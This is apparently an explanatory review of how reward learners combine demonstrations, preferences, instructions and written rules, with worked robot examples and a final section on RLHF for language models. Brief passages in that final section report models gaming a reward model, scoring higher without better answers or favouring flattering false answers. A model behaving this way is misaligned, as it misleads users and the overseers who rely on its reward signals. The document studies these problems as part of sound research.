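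Some instructions have several readings even for a careful listener. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) lists cases such as "the cup" when there are several cups, and "to the left of" when the answer depends on where the observer stands. *ARS* (2026) had to clarify a standard robot task because it did not specify whose viewpoint "left" and "right" referred to. The robot could ask, but according to *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models tend to answer immediately instead of finding out what the user wants.

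Comparing a demonstration with a shortest path does not help if the person was not attending to the feature in question. Someone whose distance from the laptop varies between recordings may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe both possibilities with one formula:

P(τ) ∝ exp(sum of βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ) over all features i)

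φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits equally well. Their robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them. It names those features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. Unguided extra demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and extra demonstrations given after people had watched the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The differences were statistically clear but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not the robot's ability to work out what to ask.

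The method also uses a language model to drop features that a typical person would not care about. This saves the user from pointless questions, but the user may never be asked about an unusual concern. ALGAE has the same weakness, and Peng and colleagues say it works only when the language model's predictions match what the user wants. Someone who wants the mug kept away from a cheap-looking bowl because the bowl was a gift would have to say so.

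Other preferences are hard to put into words, such as how a person likes to be handed a cup. Demonstrations can convey them if the state records the relevant movement. But if that movement has no name, the language model may mark it as irrelevant, and the masking loss then trains the reward to ignore it even though the demonstrations show that it matters.

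## What should a learner do when the signals disagree?

Suppose the person with the mug demonstrates route B, and the learner knows that passing near people doesn't matter to them (c = 0). Choosing B over the shorter route A implies that b, the penalty for each unit of laptop exposure, is at least 1. The same person then watches two recordings from another room and prefers a route of length 4 that exposes the laptop by 2 units to a route of length 5 that avoids it. This implies that b is at most 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set for several signals as the overlap of their separate feasible sets, which is empty here because no value of b satisfies both bounds.

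The learner has to treat at least one signal as mistaken, and the reward it learns depends on which one. b = 0.5 fits both signals if the demonstrated route may have been one point worse than the best, while b = 1 fits both if the preferred recording may have been one point worse than the other. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how reliable each signal is.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

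*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every signal as a choice from a set of options. For a preference, the options are the two recordings being compared. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stand still rather than follow the trajectory it was about to take. For an instruction, the options are all the things the person could have said. "Do not go into the water" is unlikely to mean "stand still", because a person who wanted that would have said so.

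The probability of a choice under a reward R is a general form of the maximum-entropy and Bradley–Terry formulas:

P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) / (sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all options)

where R(choice) is the return of the trajectory that the choice stands for. The coefficient β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. If the signals are independent once the reward is known, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. No reward is ruled out completely, so contradictory signals no longer leave the learner with nothing.

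But multiplying the likelihoods can let many quick judgments outweigh a few considered ones. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely rewards, a careful one with b = 2 and a hasty one with b = 0. Three people demonstrate route B. Twenty online raters then glance at recordings of A and B, and 13 of them choose A. With β = 1, each demonstration is 6.7 times as likely under the careful reward. Each vote for A is 7.4 times as likely under the hasty reward, and each vote for B is 7.4 times as likely under the careful one, so the seven votes for B cancel seven of the votes for A, and the remaining six outweigh the three demonstrations.

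| β for demonstrations | β for raters | Demonstrations favour careful by | Raters favour hasty by | Probability of careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 302 | 163,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 302 | 403 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 302 | 20 | 94% |
| 3 | 1 | 65 million | 163,000 | 99.8% |

The same 23 signals can support either reward, depending on β. The raters' answers give some evidence about their β. If the hasty reward were right and β were 1, about 88% of raters should have chosen A, but only 65% did.

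A lower β gives each answer less weight but doesn't limit their total effect. With 20 raters, the demonstrations outweigh the answers if the raters' β is below 0.48. With 200 raters who split in the same proportions, β would have to be below 0.048.

### Getting β wrong

Many methods use one fixed value of β, such as 1, for every kind of signal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person's choice is g points worse than their best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). For a two-point gap, this limit is 14% with β = 1 and 0.25% with β = 3. A learner that sets β too high therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward, whereas setting it too low mostly leaves the learner less certain than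 it could be.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known reward, asking for feedback based on it, and finding the value that made their answers most probable. In simulated grid worlds, 20 such answers worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. The fitted value also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes, because a single number cannot describe every bias. In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slip. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which were easy to answer.

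The value of β also affects which signal the learner should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative signal when people were highly reliable, but comparisons were better when people were unreliable at both demonstrating and comparing. The usual advice to collect demonstrations first, which Bıyık and colleagues support with a proof under their own model, therefore depends on how well people can demonstrate the task.

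*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the learner misjudges how reliable one of its signals is. The method multiplies the probabilities of demonstrations, preferences, ratings and emergency stops, without hand-set weights. In two small grid tasks, the learner received one demonstration, 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, all simulated. When the preferences were almost random but the learner took them to be reliable, the policy kept at least 90% of its performance. When the demonstration was the noisy signal, the policy kept 38% in one task and 50% in the other.

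A single bad demonstration thus did more damage than 64 bad preferences, the reverse of the mug example. This is probably because the formula treats each step of a demonstration as a separate choice, and the learner assumed a β of 10 for every one. Even without hand-set weights, the designer still has to judge which signals to trust when choosing β.

### Signals that share a mistake

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the signals err independently. If all 20 raters watched through a camera that hid the laptop, they made one mistake between them, and the product counts it 20 times. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the case where errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors of k sources have correlation ρ, those sources are worth

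k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 raters are worth 3.0 independent raters, and 200 are worth only 3.3. The formula is a rough guide for yes-or-no answers, but scaling down the raters' evidence in this way (with β back at 1) gives the careful reward a probability of 98% with either number of raters. Unlike a lower β, the correlation limits how much further answers of the same kind can add.

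A learner can also discount reports from the same source too much. Shao and colleagues told four language models to count each source only once when combining several reports. When reports from the same source had independent errors, this instruction made the estimates worse for three of the four models.

Sometimes signals depend on each other because a person cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing it away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm, so a robot that interprets the push in isolation infers that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The paper's method scores the whole sequence of corrections by adding up the rewards of the successive corrected trajectories and subtracting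 a penalty for the person's effort. In user studies, it did better than either treating each correction separately or looking only at the final trajectory.

### Combining rewards that conflict

When the learner has a wrong model of one signal, multiplying can make it confident in a reward that neither signal supports well. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her actions that she prefers cake. Every candidate reward is then very unlikely under one of the two, and rescaling these tiny probabilities to add up to one is likely to produce nonsense. The researchers instead want the learner to become less certain. They ask four things of the resulting distribution over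 rewards:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source has some weights wrong.
- It should include the trade-offs in between. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, she may want one of moderate price and length.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should favour that behaviour.
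- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely.

Adding the two rewards can fail badly. In one of the paper's examples, one reward counts only the first feature of a state and the other only the second. Either reward alone would lead the agent to a state that also has a third feature, but their sum leads it to a different state without that feature.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights:

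1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the laptop penalty).
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from one pursuing the second.
3. Run maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set, as if one person had produced it, and keep the reward it finds.
4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution.

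IRL matches the average feature counts of the mixed trajectories. Because the true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, the resulting expected return is a weighted average of the two original policies' returns. If those policies earn 10 and 4 under the true reward, a mixture with a quarter from the first earns 5.5. An agent that follows any reward in the distribution therefore earns, in expectation, at least as much as the worse of the two original policies, provided that it plans with the same amount of noise that IRL assumed.

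No method met all four requirements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested several in a small cooking game, using an agent that avoids ruling out any goal that might be correct. The agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other toast, and both gave a little for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, because an agent following either reward would never make pasta. With MIRD-IF, a variant that also mixes individual weights from the two sources, it kept the flour in case the weights for cake and toast were both wrong. MIRD is the better choice if we trust what the sources agree on, and MIRD-IF if we don't.

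In another test, one reward favoured toast and the other gave a smaller amount for cake, so the agent should have made dough and then waited. When the rewards were added together, the agent always made toast. The two MIRD methods kept the choice open more reliably than any method that combined the weights directly, though agents using them sometimes did nothing.

The tests covered only this game. The method requires a known environment with few enough states to list, rewards that are weighted sums of features, and a full run of IRL for every sample. LEOPARD, which uses orderings, works with neural-network rewards but again multiplies probabilities.

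Signals may also conflict because people want different things. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes each source judges by its own altered reward, as passengers and safety engineers might when rating the same drive. *LEMUR* (2026) keeps a separate reward model for each teacher. On a simulated half-cheetah, it retained over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the true rewards, even when the two teachers disagreed strongly. Keeping separate models does not determine whose wishes should prevail when the robot cannot satisfy both.

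### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually check a reward they have written in a few situations, so it is most trustworthy there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the engineer wants:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training environment)

The expected return is measured for the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment. One way to approximate the calculation is to pretend the engineer supplied β demonstrations of this behaviour and run IRL on them.

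In the main example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. Training contained no lava, so changing the weight on lava would have made no difference there, and the learner treats all such weights as equally plausible. The robot then samples plausible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them, which keeps it away from lava. In tests, the robot entered lava less often with this method than when it followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only raw measurements of the terrain. The method worked less well when the engineer had written the reward using the output of a terrain classifier.

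This approach can also remove an apparent conflict. Suppose an engineer tests the mug robot in rooms without laptops, then tells it only to minimise distance. The missing laptop penalty then gives no evidence about b, so a later demonstration of route B does not contradict the written reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to several written rewards, each designed for its own environment.

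Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the engineer's errors are random, so an engineer who makes the same mistake in every environment would still mislead the robot.

### Should a rule override demonstrations?

As β approaches infinity, the noisy-choice formula becomes a hard constraint, and the learner rejects every reward under which another option was better than the person's choice. A rule can also restrict the robot's behaviour directly. The table compares three forms of a laptop rule in two rooms, one with a long detour and one where every route exposes the laptop.

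| Form of the rule | Length 4 with exposure 2, or length 10 with exposure 0 | Length 4 with exposure 2, or length 5 with exposure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: no exposure | Takes the detour | No permitted route |
| Penalty: 2 points per unit of exposure | Takes the short route (−8 against −10) | Takes the less exposed route (−7 against −8) |
| Slack: exposure of at most 1 | Takes the detour | Takes the less exposed route |

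As before, a long enough detour outweighs any fixed penalty. The rule with slack works in both rooms, although the robot will use up its allowance whenever that saves distance. If every route had an exposure above 1, neither the rule with slack nor the hard rule could be satisfied. Djeumou and colleagues handle this problem with a large penalty for falling short.

Letting a rule override demonstrations is easiest to justify when a violation would be severe. With any finite β, enough contrary demonstrations will outweigh the rule, and they may all reflect the same bad habit, such as driving on gravel. Jeon and colleagues point out that learning from users takes control away from designers. They think this may be desirable for a home robot, but that designers of self-driving cars may need to fix some constraints in advance.

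An overriding rule is safe to rely on only if its author foresaw every situation, and the lava example shows how easily an author can miss one. If skilled people repeatedly carry the mug past a closed laptop, the rule is probably too broad, but a robot that always puts the rule first cannot learn this from them. Overriding therefore makes most sense for rules that prevent serious harm, have reliable detectors and can be obeyed wherever the robot will work. Other rules are better treated as strong evidence.

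Either way, a conflict is a good reason to ask the person. Someone could show the raters the laptop and repeat the question about routes A and B. Krasheninnikov et al. and Hadfield-Menell et al. both expect such questions to be important, but neither group tested them.

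## How much extra information is enough?

Every extra question takes someone's time, so a designer needs to know when the learner can stop asking. That depends on how the robot will use the reward and which questions the person answers. A robot needs little information to repeat a task in the room where someone demonstrated it, but it can need much more to plan in a new room. A single comparison in the right room can also resolve an ambiguity about the reward that no number of comparisons in another room would resolve.

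### Measuring what is still missing

Lazzati and Metelli express the missing information as a number. They start from the overlap of the signals' feasible sets. The designer then defines a loss L(r, x), the cost of making choice x if r is the true reward. For a robot planning a route, x is the route and the loss is the return it gives up compared with the best route under r. The robust choice is the x with the smallest worst-case loss, and Lazzati and Metelli call the size of that loss the uninformativeness of the signals:

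uninformativeness = min over choices x of (max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x))

If this number is zero, the learner has enough information for that use. A designer who can accept a loss of 1 can stop collecting feedback once the number falls to 1.

Under Skalse and colleagues' stricter, yes-or-no test, the data are enough only if every reward they leave possible gives the same result in the intended use. Suppose a robot must choose between two routes, and two rewards remain possible. The first route is better by 1 point under one reward, and the second is better by 0.1 points under the other. The data fail the test because the best route is different under each reward. But a robot that takes the first route can lose at most 0.1 points, which may not matter.

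Whether a demonstration gives enough information depends on how it will be used. After watching the person take route B, a robot may only have to match the person's return in that room. It can then take B too, with zero loss whatever the person cares about. To choose a route in a new room, it has to know how the person would trade off length, the laptop and closeness to people. Learning the exact weight the person gives each of these takes still more information.

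Several consistent signals can still be too few to answer a simple question. In a simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, a user valued balls, squares and triangles on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much she would prefer a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left, and the true answer was 0.39. It received one demonstration and five comparisons, which left every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so it couldn't tell which driver she preferred. The robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64. The researchers generated the feedback at random, so better-chosen questions might have narrowed the range further.

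### What each signal is worth to the mug robot

In the new room, the robot can take route D or route E. Route D has length 4, exposes the laptop by 2 units and passes near a person. Route E has length 6 and avoids both the laptop and the person. Suppose the learner knows that b, the penalty for exposing the laptop, and c, the value of passing near a person, are each between 0 and 3. D's return minus E's return is 2 − 2b + 2c.

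After the demonstration of route B, every reward with 2b + c ≥ 2 is still possible. If the robot takes E, the worst case is reward Y (b = 0, c = 3), under which it loses 8. If it takes D, the worst case is reward X (b = 3, c = 0), under which it loses 4. A cautious robot therefore takes D and carries the mug past the laptop, which is the wrong route if the person's true reward is X.

Each row below adds one piece of information to the demonstration.

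| Added information | New condition | Worst loss for E | Worst loss for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 | 4 |
| "Delivered" labels on every route | None | 8 | 4 |
| The person prefers C to A | b ≥ 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The person prefers E to D | b ≥ c + 1 | 0 | 4 |
| "It doesn't matter how close you pass to people" | c = 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A new ban on passing the laptop | None | 0 | Not allowed |

The success labels add nothing because every route delivers the mug. Preferring C to A shows that the person cares about the laptop but doesn't constrain c, so E could still score 4 points less than D. The robot could toss a coin to halve its expected worst-case loss, but it would then go past the laptop half the time. A preference for E over D settles the choice directly. The instruction also settles it, though indirectly, because if c is zero, the demonstration implies that b is at least 1.

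The ban determines this choice but doesn't show what the person wants, so it doesn't rule out Y. Suppose a third room has no laptop, and the robot can take a route of length 4 or a route of length 6 that passes near a person, with a closeness of 1. Under X, the returns are −4 and −6, so the robot should take the short route. Under Y, they are −4 and −3, so a robot that has learned Y takes the longer route unnecessarily.

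These results depend on the assumed limits. If b could be as high as 6, taking D could lose 10 points, and the cautious robot would take E from the start. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* raises this objection to worst-case methods. These methods need some limit on the rewards, because otherwise the worst case is infinite. It is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. The methods can also be too conservative and hard to compute.

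The paper instead minimises the average loss over the feasible set. In the mug example, this doesn't help if every allowed pair of b and c gets equal weight, because D's return is then 1.9 points higher than E's on average. Equal weights are also biased before any demonstration, since they imply an 89% chance that the person will take B in the first room, an 11% chance of A and no chance of C. The paper therefore weights rewards so that the learner starts with no bias towards any policy the expert might demonstrate.

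The worst-case loss also depends on what the designer assumes about the person. If the person's preference for C over A might be wrong by one point, the condition becomes b ≥ 1.5, and E's worst loss rises from 4 to 5. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a designer can always lower the measured loss by assuming more about the person. If the assumption is false, the true loss may be higher than measured.

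### Caution without side information

PAGAR, the algorithm from Zhou and Li that trains one policy on a set of rewards, applies the same worst-case idea without asking for anything beyond demonstrations. It keeps every candidate reward whose fit is at least a threshold δ. In the simplest version,

fit(r) = (return of the demonstrations under r) − (best possible return under r)

With δ = −1, the set contains every reward under which the best policy beats the demonstrations by at most one point. This includes some useful rewards that an exact fit would exclude, such as the earlier task-aligned reward with b = 3 and c = −3, under which the demonstrated route B scores one point less than C.

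PAGAR then trains two policies. The protagonist is the policy that the robot will use. The antagonist learns to do as well as possible under the current reward, which shows how much better the protagonist could have done. Each round has three steps:

1. The antagonist trains on the current reward.
2. The protagonist trains on the same reward, using its own attempts and the antagonist's.
3. The algorithm changes the reward to widen the gap between the two policies' returns, with a penalty if the fit falls below δ.

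This gap is called regret. The protagonist policy that minimises the largest regret is the robust choice for planning, though it may not be the best policy under any single candidate reward.

Zhou and Li prove that this avoids failure under two conditions. Suppose, for example, that under every task-aligned candidate, policies that earn 9 to 10 points succeed, policies that earn 0 to 2 points fail, and policies that earn between 2 and 9 points could do either. The first condition is that the ranges of successful and failing returns are both narrower than the gap between them, which is 7 points here. The second is that some policy succeeds under every aligned candidate and has a regret below 7 under every misaligned one.

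The protagonist has the smallest worst-case regret of any policy, so its regret is also below 7 under every candidate. It therefore earns more than 3 points under an aligned reward, which is above the failing range. The theorem guarantees success if some policy has regret below 1 under every candidate, because the protagonist then earns more than 9. A later version of the theorems instead requires that some policy come close enough to the demonstrations.

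The new room in the mug example violates the second condition. The acceptable route, E, has a regret of 8 under Y, but the gap between E and D under X is only 4. The guarantee also fails in general if the candidates conflict too much. If the set contains both a reward and its negative, no policy can do well under both. A high δ excludes such conflicts but may also exclude every aligned reward. Checking the conditions directly requires knowing which rewards are aligned, so Zhou and Li suggest adjusting the threshold based on the trained policy's performance.

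PAGAR was tested in two small mazes. One was the Door-Key game, and in the other the agent had to pass through an opening in a wall to reach a target. The layout changed every episode, and the agent saw only a small area in front of it. With 10 demonstrations, adding PAGAR to GAIL, or to a variant called VAIL, produced good policies with less practice than either method needed alone. With one demonstration, PAGAR with VAIL still learned well, with much less practice than VAIL alone. PAGAR also did better than the baselines when the 10 demonstrations came from a maze with one wall and the agents practised in mazes with more walls or four rooms.

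These mazes suit the method because an attempt either reaches the target or doesn't, which tends to separate aligned rewards from misaligned ones. Zhou and Li's reward program also needed only one demonstration in Door-Key, but its programmer had already listed the events that mattered. PAGAR had no such list, so its result is better evidence that caution can help a method learn more from a single demonstration.

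### How much did the experiments use?

Some methods lose little when demonstrations are scarce. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that cutting the number of expert trajectories from 10 to 1 lowered the return by 9% on a simulated half-cheetah, 16% on a one-legged hopper and 25% on a two-legged walker. Extra demonstrations can also stop helping before the robot has mastered the task. In *Generalize and Guide* (2026), a learner that had first seen demonstrations of other tasks succeeded 80% of the time at one button-pressing task with five demonstrations, but its performance on block stacking levelled off well below full success. The paper suggests that further progress on block stacking would need a more sophisticated reward function or a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

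The table compares these five demonstrations with the amounts of information used in experiments on other signals.

| Signal | Study or method | What people supplied | What else the learner had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | *Generalize and Guide* | 5 demonstrations | Demonstrations of other tasks | 80% success at pressing a button |
| Logical rules | Puranic and colleagues | Rules and 3 demonstrations | Exact labels for obstacles and the goal | Learned a small grid task for which the baseline used 70 demonstrations |
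| Success labels | Singh and colleagues | 80 photographs and 25 answers | 1.5 hours of robot practice | 100% success at pushing a mug onto a coaster |
| Success labels and demonstrations | HIL-SERL | About 1,200 labelled images, 20 to 30 demonstrations, and corrections | 1 to 6 hours of robot practice | Success in every evaluation trial |
| Preferences | Palan and colleagues | 1 demonstration and 15 answers | A list of relevant features | People rated the robot above one trained by IRL on 5 demonstrations |
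| Preferences | Ibarz and colleagues | 3 to 9 expert episodes and up to 6,800 comparisons | Extensive practice in Atari games | Better than imitation in 7 of 9 games |
| Instructions | Hwang and colleagues | Instructions and 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences | A language model and a description of the state | 44.8% smaller shortfall than without masks |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Comparing two clips may take seconds, while giving a demonstration on a real robot arm can take minutes and require some skill. The tasks and measures of success also differ. Most importantly, the studies that used little feedback usually had other information as well. The 15 answers in Palan and colleagues' study were enough to set the weights on a few known features, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' reward model had to learn what mattered in each game from clips of the screen.

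Most of these numbers are also the amounts researchers chose to collect, not the minimum that would have worked. Collecting more data doesn't guarantee success either, since Tien and colleagues' robots often failed even with more than 52,000 error-free comparisons. The table is therefore more useful for planning a first attempt than for deciding when to stop collecting data.

### Information from other rooms and other people

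Collecting data in another room can help more than collecting more data in the first one. In the mug example, the first room has three routes, so there are three possible comparisons. If the person answers all three without error, the learner finds out that B beats A, B beats C and C beats A, but E still has a worst loss of 4 in the new room. One comparison between D and E lowers that loss to zero.

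*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave this kind of ambiguity even with unlimited, idealised feedback, because the feedback can only reveal trade-offs on which the routes in that environment differ. In the paper's example, a reward taught in one environment works in both, but a reward taught in the other does not. The same dependence on layout appeared across 200 random layouts. A teacher with a limited number of questions must therefore choose the environments and questions together.

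Demonstrations from two environments can be enough to learn a transferable reward if the environments' dynamics differ enough, according to proofs cited in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The proofs assume that demonstrators act as maximum-entropy IRL expects. Moving the furniture would add little if the trade-offs stayed the same. The paper itself gives algorithms for choosing which dynamics to use, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

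Several demonstrators can help in the same way if they do different things. Kim and colleagues, who need only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best return, work out when a new demonstrator must shrink the feasible set. On a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1, it is enough that

limit on the new person's shortfall < (share of their time on unseen pairs) / (number of pairs already seen)

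If the earlier data cover 100 pairs and the new person spends half their time on other pairs, a limit below 0.005 guarantees that the set shrinks. A looser limit may also work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Their main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten a trip. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so none was close to optimal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under each learned reward.

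| Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved because it favours frequent behaviour, and 19 of the 20 people ignored any given portal. The other method combined what each person knew. When later demonstrators knew about more portals than earlier ones, both methods improved, but with all 20 people maximum-entropy IRL still had a shortfall of 0.330, compared with 0.002 for the other method. Both methods had the same amount of data, so the benefit of more people depended on how the learner combined their demonstrations.

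People may also have different goals. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents that pursue different rewards in the same environment, assuming that each reward is a mixture of a few shared components. If some agents often visit the kitchen and others the office, the learner can estimate the components from both groups, so no single agent has to go everywhere. This fails for someone who cares about something nobody else does, because the shared components can't express it.

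### Choosing the next question

Lazzati and Metelli also use the worst-case loss to choose what to ask. They select the question that guarantees the largest drop in uninformativeness, whatever the answer. After the demonstration of route B, uninformativeness in the new room is 4. The robot could ask the person to compare either A with C or D with E.

| Question | Answer | Uninformativeness afterwards |
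|---|---|---|
| A or C? | A | 2 |
| A or C? | C | 4 |
| D or E? | D | 0 |
| D or E? | E | 0 |

Asking about A and C might not help, while asking about D and E is certain to settle the choice. This rule differs from that of Bıyık and colleagues, who choose the question that reveals the most about the reward. Learning c precisely wastes the person's time if the robot will never pass anyone. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar principle to demonstrations, choosing where to ask for the next one so as to reduce the final policy's regret.

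Both approaches need a description of where the robot will work. If the designer doesn't know the new room yet, the robot cannot ask about routes through it. In that case, it makes sense to look for information that would help in many possible rooms, such as demonstrations under different dynamics.

### Testing a reward before using it

A designer can also test whether the learned reward is good enough, and the test should match how the reward will be used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) sets out measures of increasing strictness. The weakest checks whether the best action under the learned reward is also good under the true one. A stricter measure compares the probabilities a noisily rational agent would give each action, and the strictest compares the numerical values. In the first room of the mug example, if X is the true reward, Y passes the weakest test because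 both make B the best route, but it would fail both stricter tests.

Training a new policy on the learned reward tests that reward directly, as McKinney and colleagues' experiments showed, but it can take a lot of compute. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned reward and the true reward rank a large, diverse set of trajectories. This requires no policy training and checks the whole ranking, whereas a trained policy shows only the behaviour that scored highest. Outside a benchmark there is no true reward, so people would have to rank the trajectories.

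A few ranking errors on the trajectories with the highest predicted return can matter more than thousands of correct rankings elsewhere, as Tien and colleagues' failed policies showed. A ranking test is therefore better at rejecting bad rewards than at approving good ones. The test is more demanding if its trajectories include likely mistakes and come from the places where the robot will work.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy on the current reward, then collects feedback on trajectories from that policy and a reference policy. If the new policy has found a way to score highly without doing the task, its trajectories expose the error, and the feedback corrects the reward for the next round. The paper proves that total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to the square root of T, so the average regret per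 round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that training finds the best policy for each reward. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with a neural network and a real robot, so finding no errors in one round is evidence only about the policy that people have just checked.

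## Do these combinations work for language models?

Developers train language models with the same kinds of signals they use for robots, and combining those signals often helps here too. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, a reward learned from both demonstrations and preferences gave better results than one learned from preferences alone. As with robots, a model can still learn to get higher scores from its grader without giving better answers.

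Methods that need a list of relevant features transfer poorly to language models, since no one can list everything that makes a text good. Some of the most informative recent work trains the model directly on explanations and written principles, without inferring a reward.

### The same signals in text

A language model is a policy that produces text. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, describe the state as the prompt plus everything written so far. An action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a complete answer is a trajectory. If the text so far is "The colour of the sky is", choosing "blue" always leads to "The colour of the sky is blue". The learner therefore has an exact model of its environment and can practise by writing more text, but it lacks the reward.

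| Signal | Form in language-model training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An example answer | A doctor's reply to a patient's question |
| Preference | A rater's choice between two answers | "The second reply is clearer" |
| Success label | The verdict of an automatic checker | The program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof |
| Sparse specification | A rubric or a set of written principles | "The reply must mention when to seek urgent care" |

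### The usual sequence and its penalty

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of the example answers, which is behavioural cloning. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model fits their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the fine-tuned model practises on new prompts and maximises

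expected reward − β × KL(new model, fine-tuned model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of 2.3β.

The best new model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β), the same formula as in the drawer experiment. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a flattering but false answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above every other answer. The false answer's probability rises to 1.2% with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a reward error only if β is large enough relative to the error.

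The penalty also has drawbacks. It discourages rare answers equally, whether they are excellent or bad. It also gives little protection against faults learned from the example answers, because the fine-tuned model already makes them often and repeating them adds almost no penalty.

### Learning one reward from both kinds of data

In RLHF, the reward model isn't trained on the demonstrations, which affect the result only through the fine-tuned model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that, in a simple case with a fixed set of possible answers, RLHF in effect learns one reward from the demonstrations and another from the preferences. It then adds the two together, regardless of how much data each is based on.

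Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Sixty of 100 demonstrations give A, but raters make ten comparisons and prefer B in nine. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A in the demonstrations and 9 to 1 for B in the comparisons, so RLHF gives A only 14% of the time. The result would be the same with ten thousand comparisons split the same way. If the learner instead fits one reward to all 110 pieces of data, it gives A 61/110 of the time, or 55%.

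Pooling isn't always better. If the raters used ten comparisons to correct a bad habit in the demonstrations, those comparisons would barely change the pooled result. Li and colleagues' full objective includes a weight on the demonstrations, so a designer still has to judge how much to trust each source.

The AIHF method alternates between two updates. The first trains the policy on the current reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The second raises the reward for demonstrated answers and lowers it for the policy's own, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and also raises the reward for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

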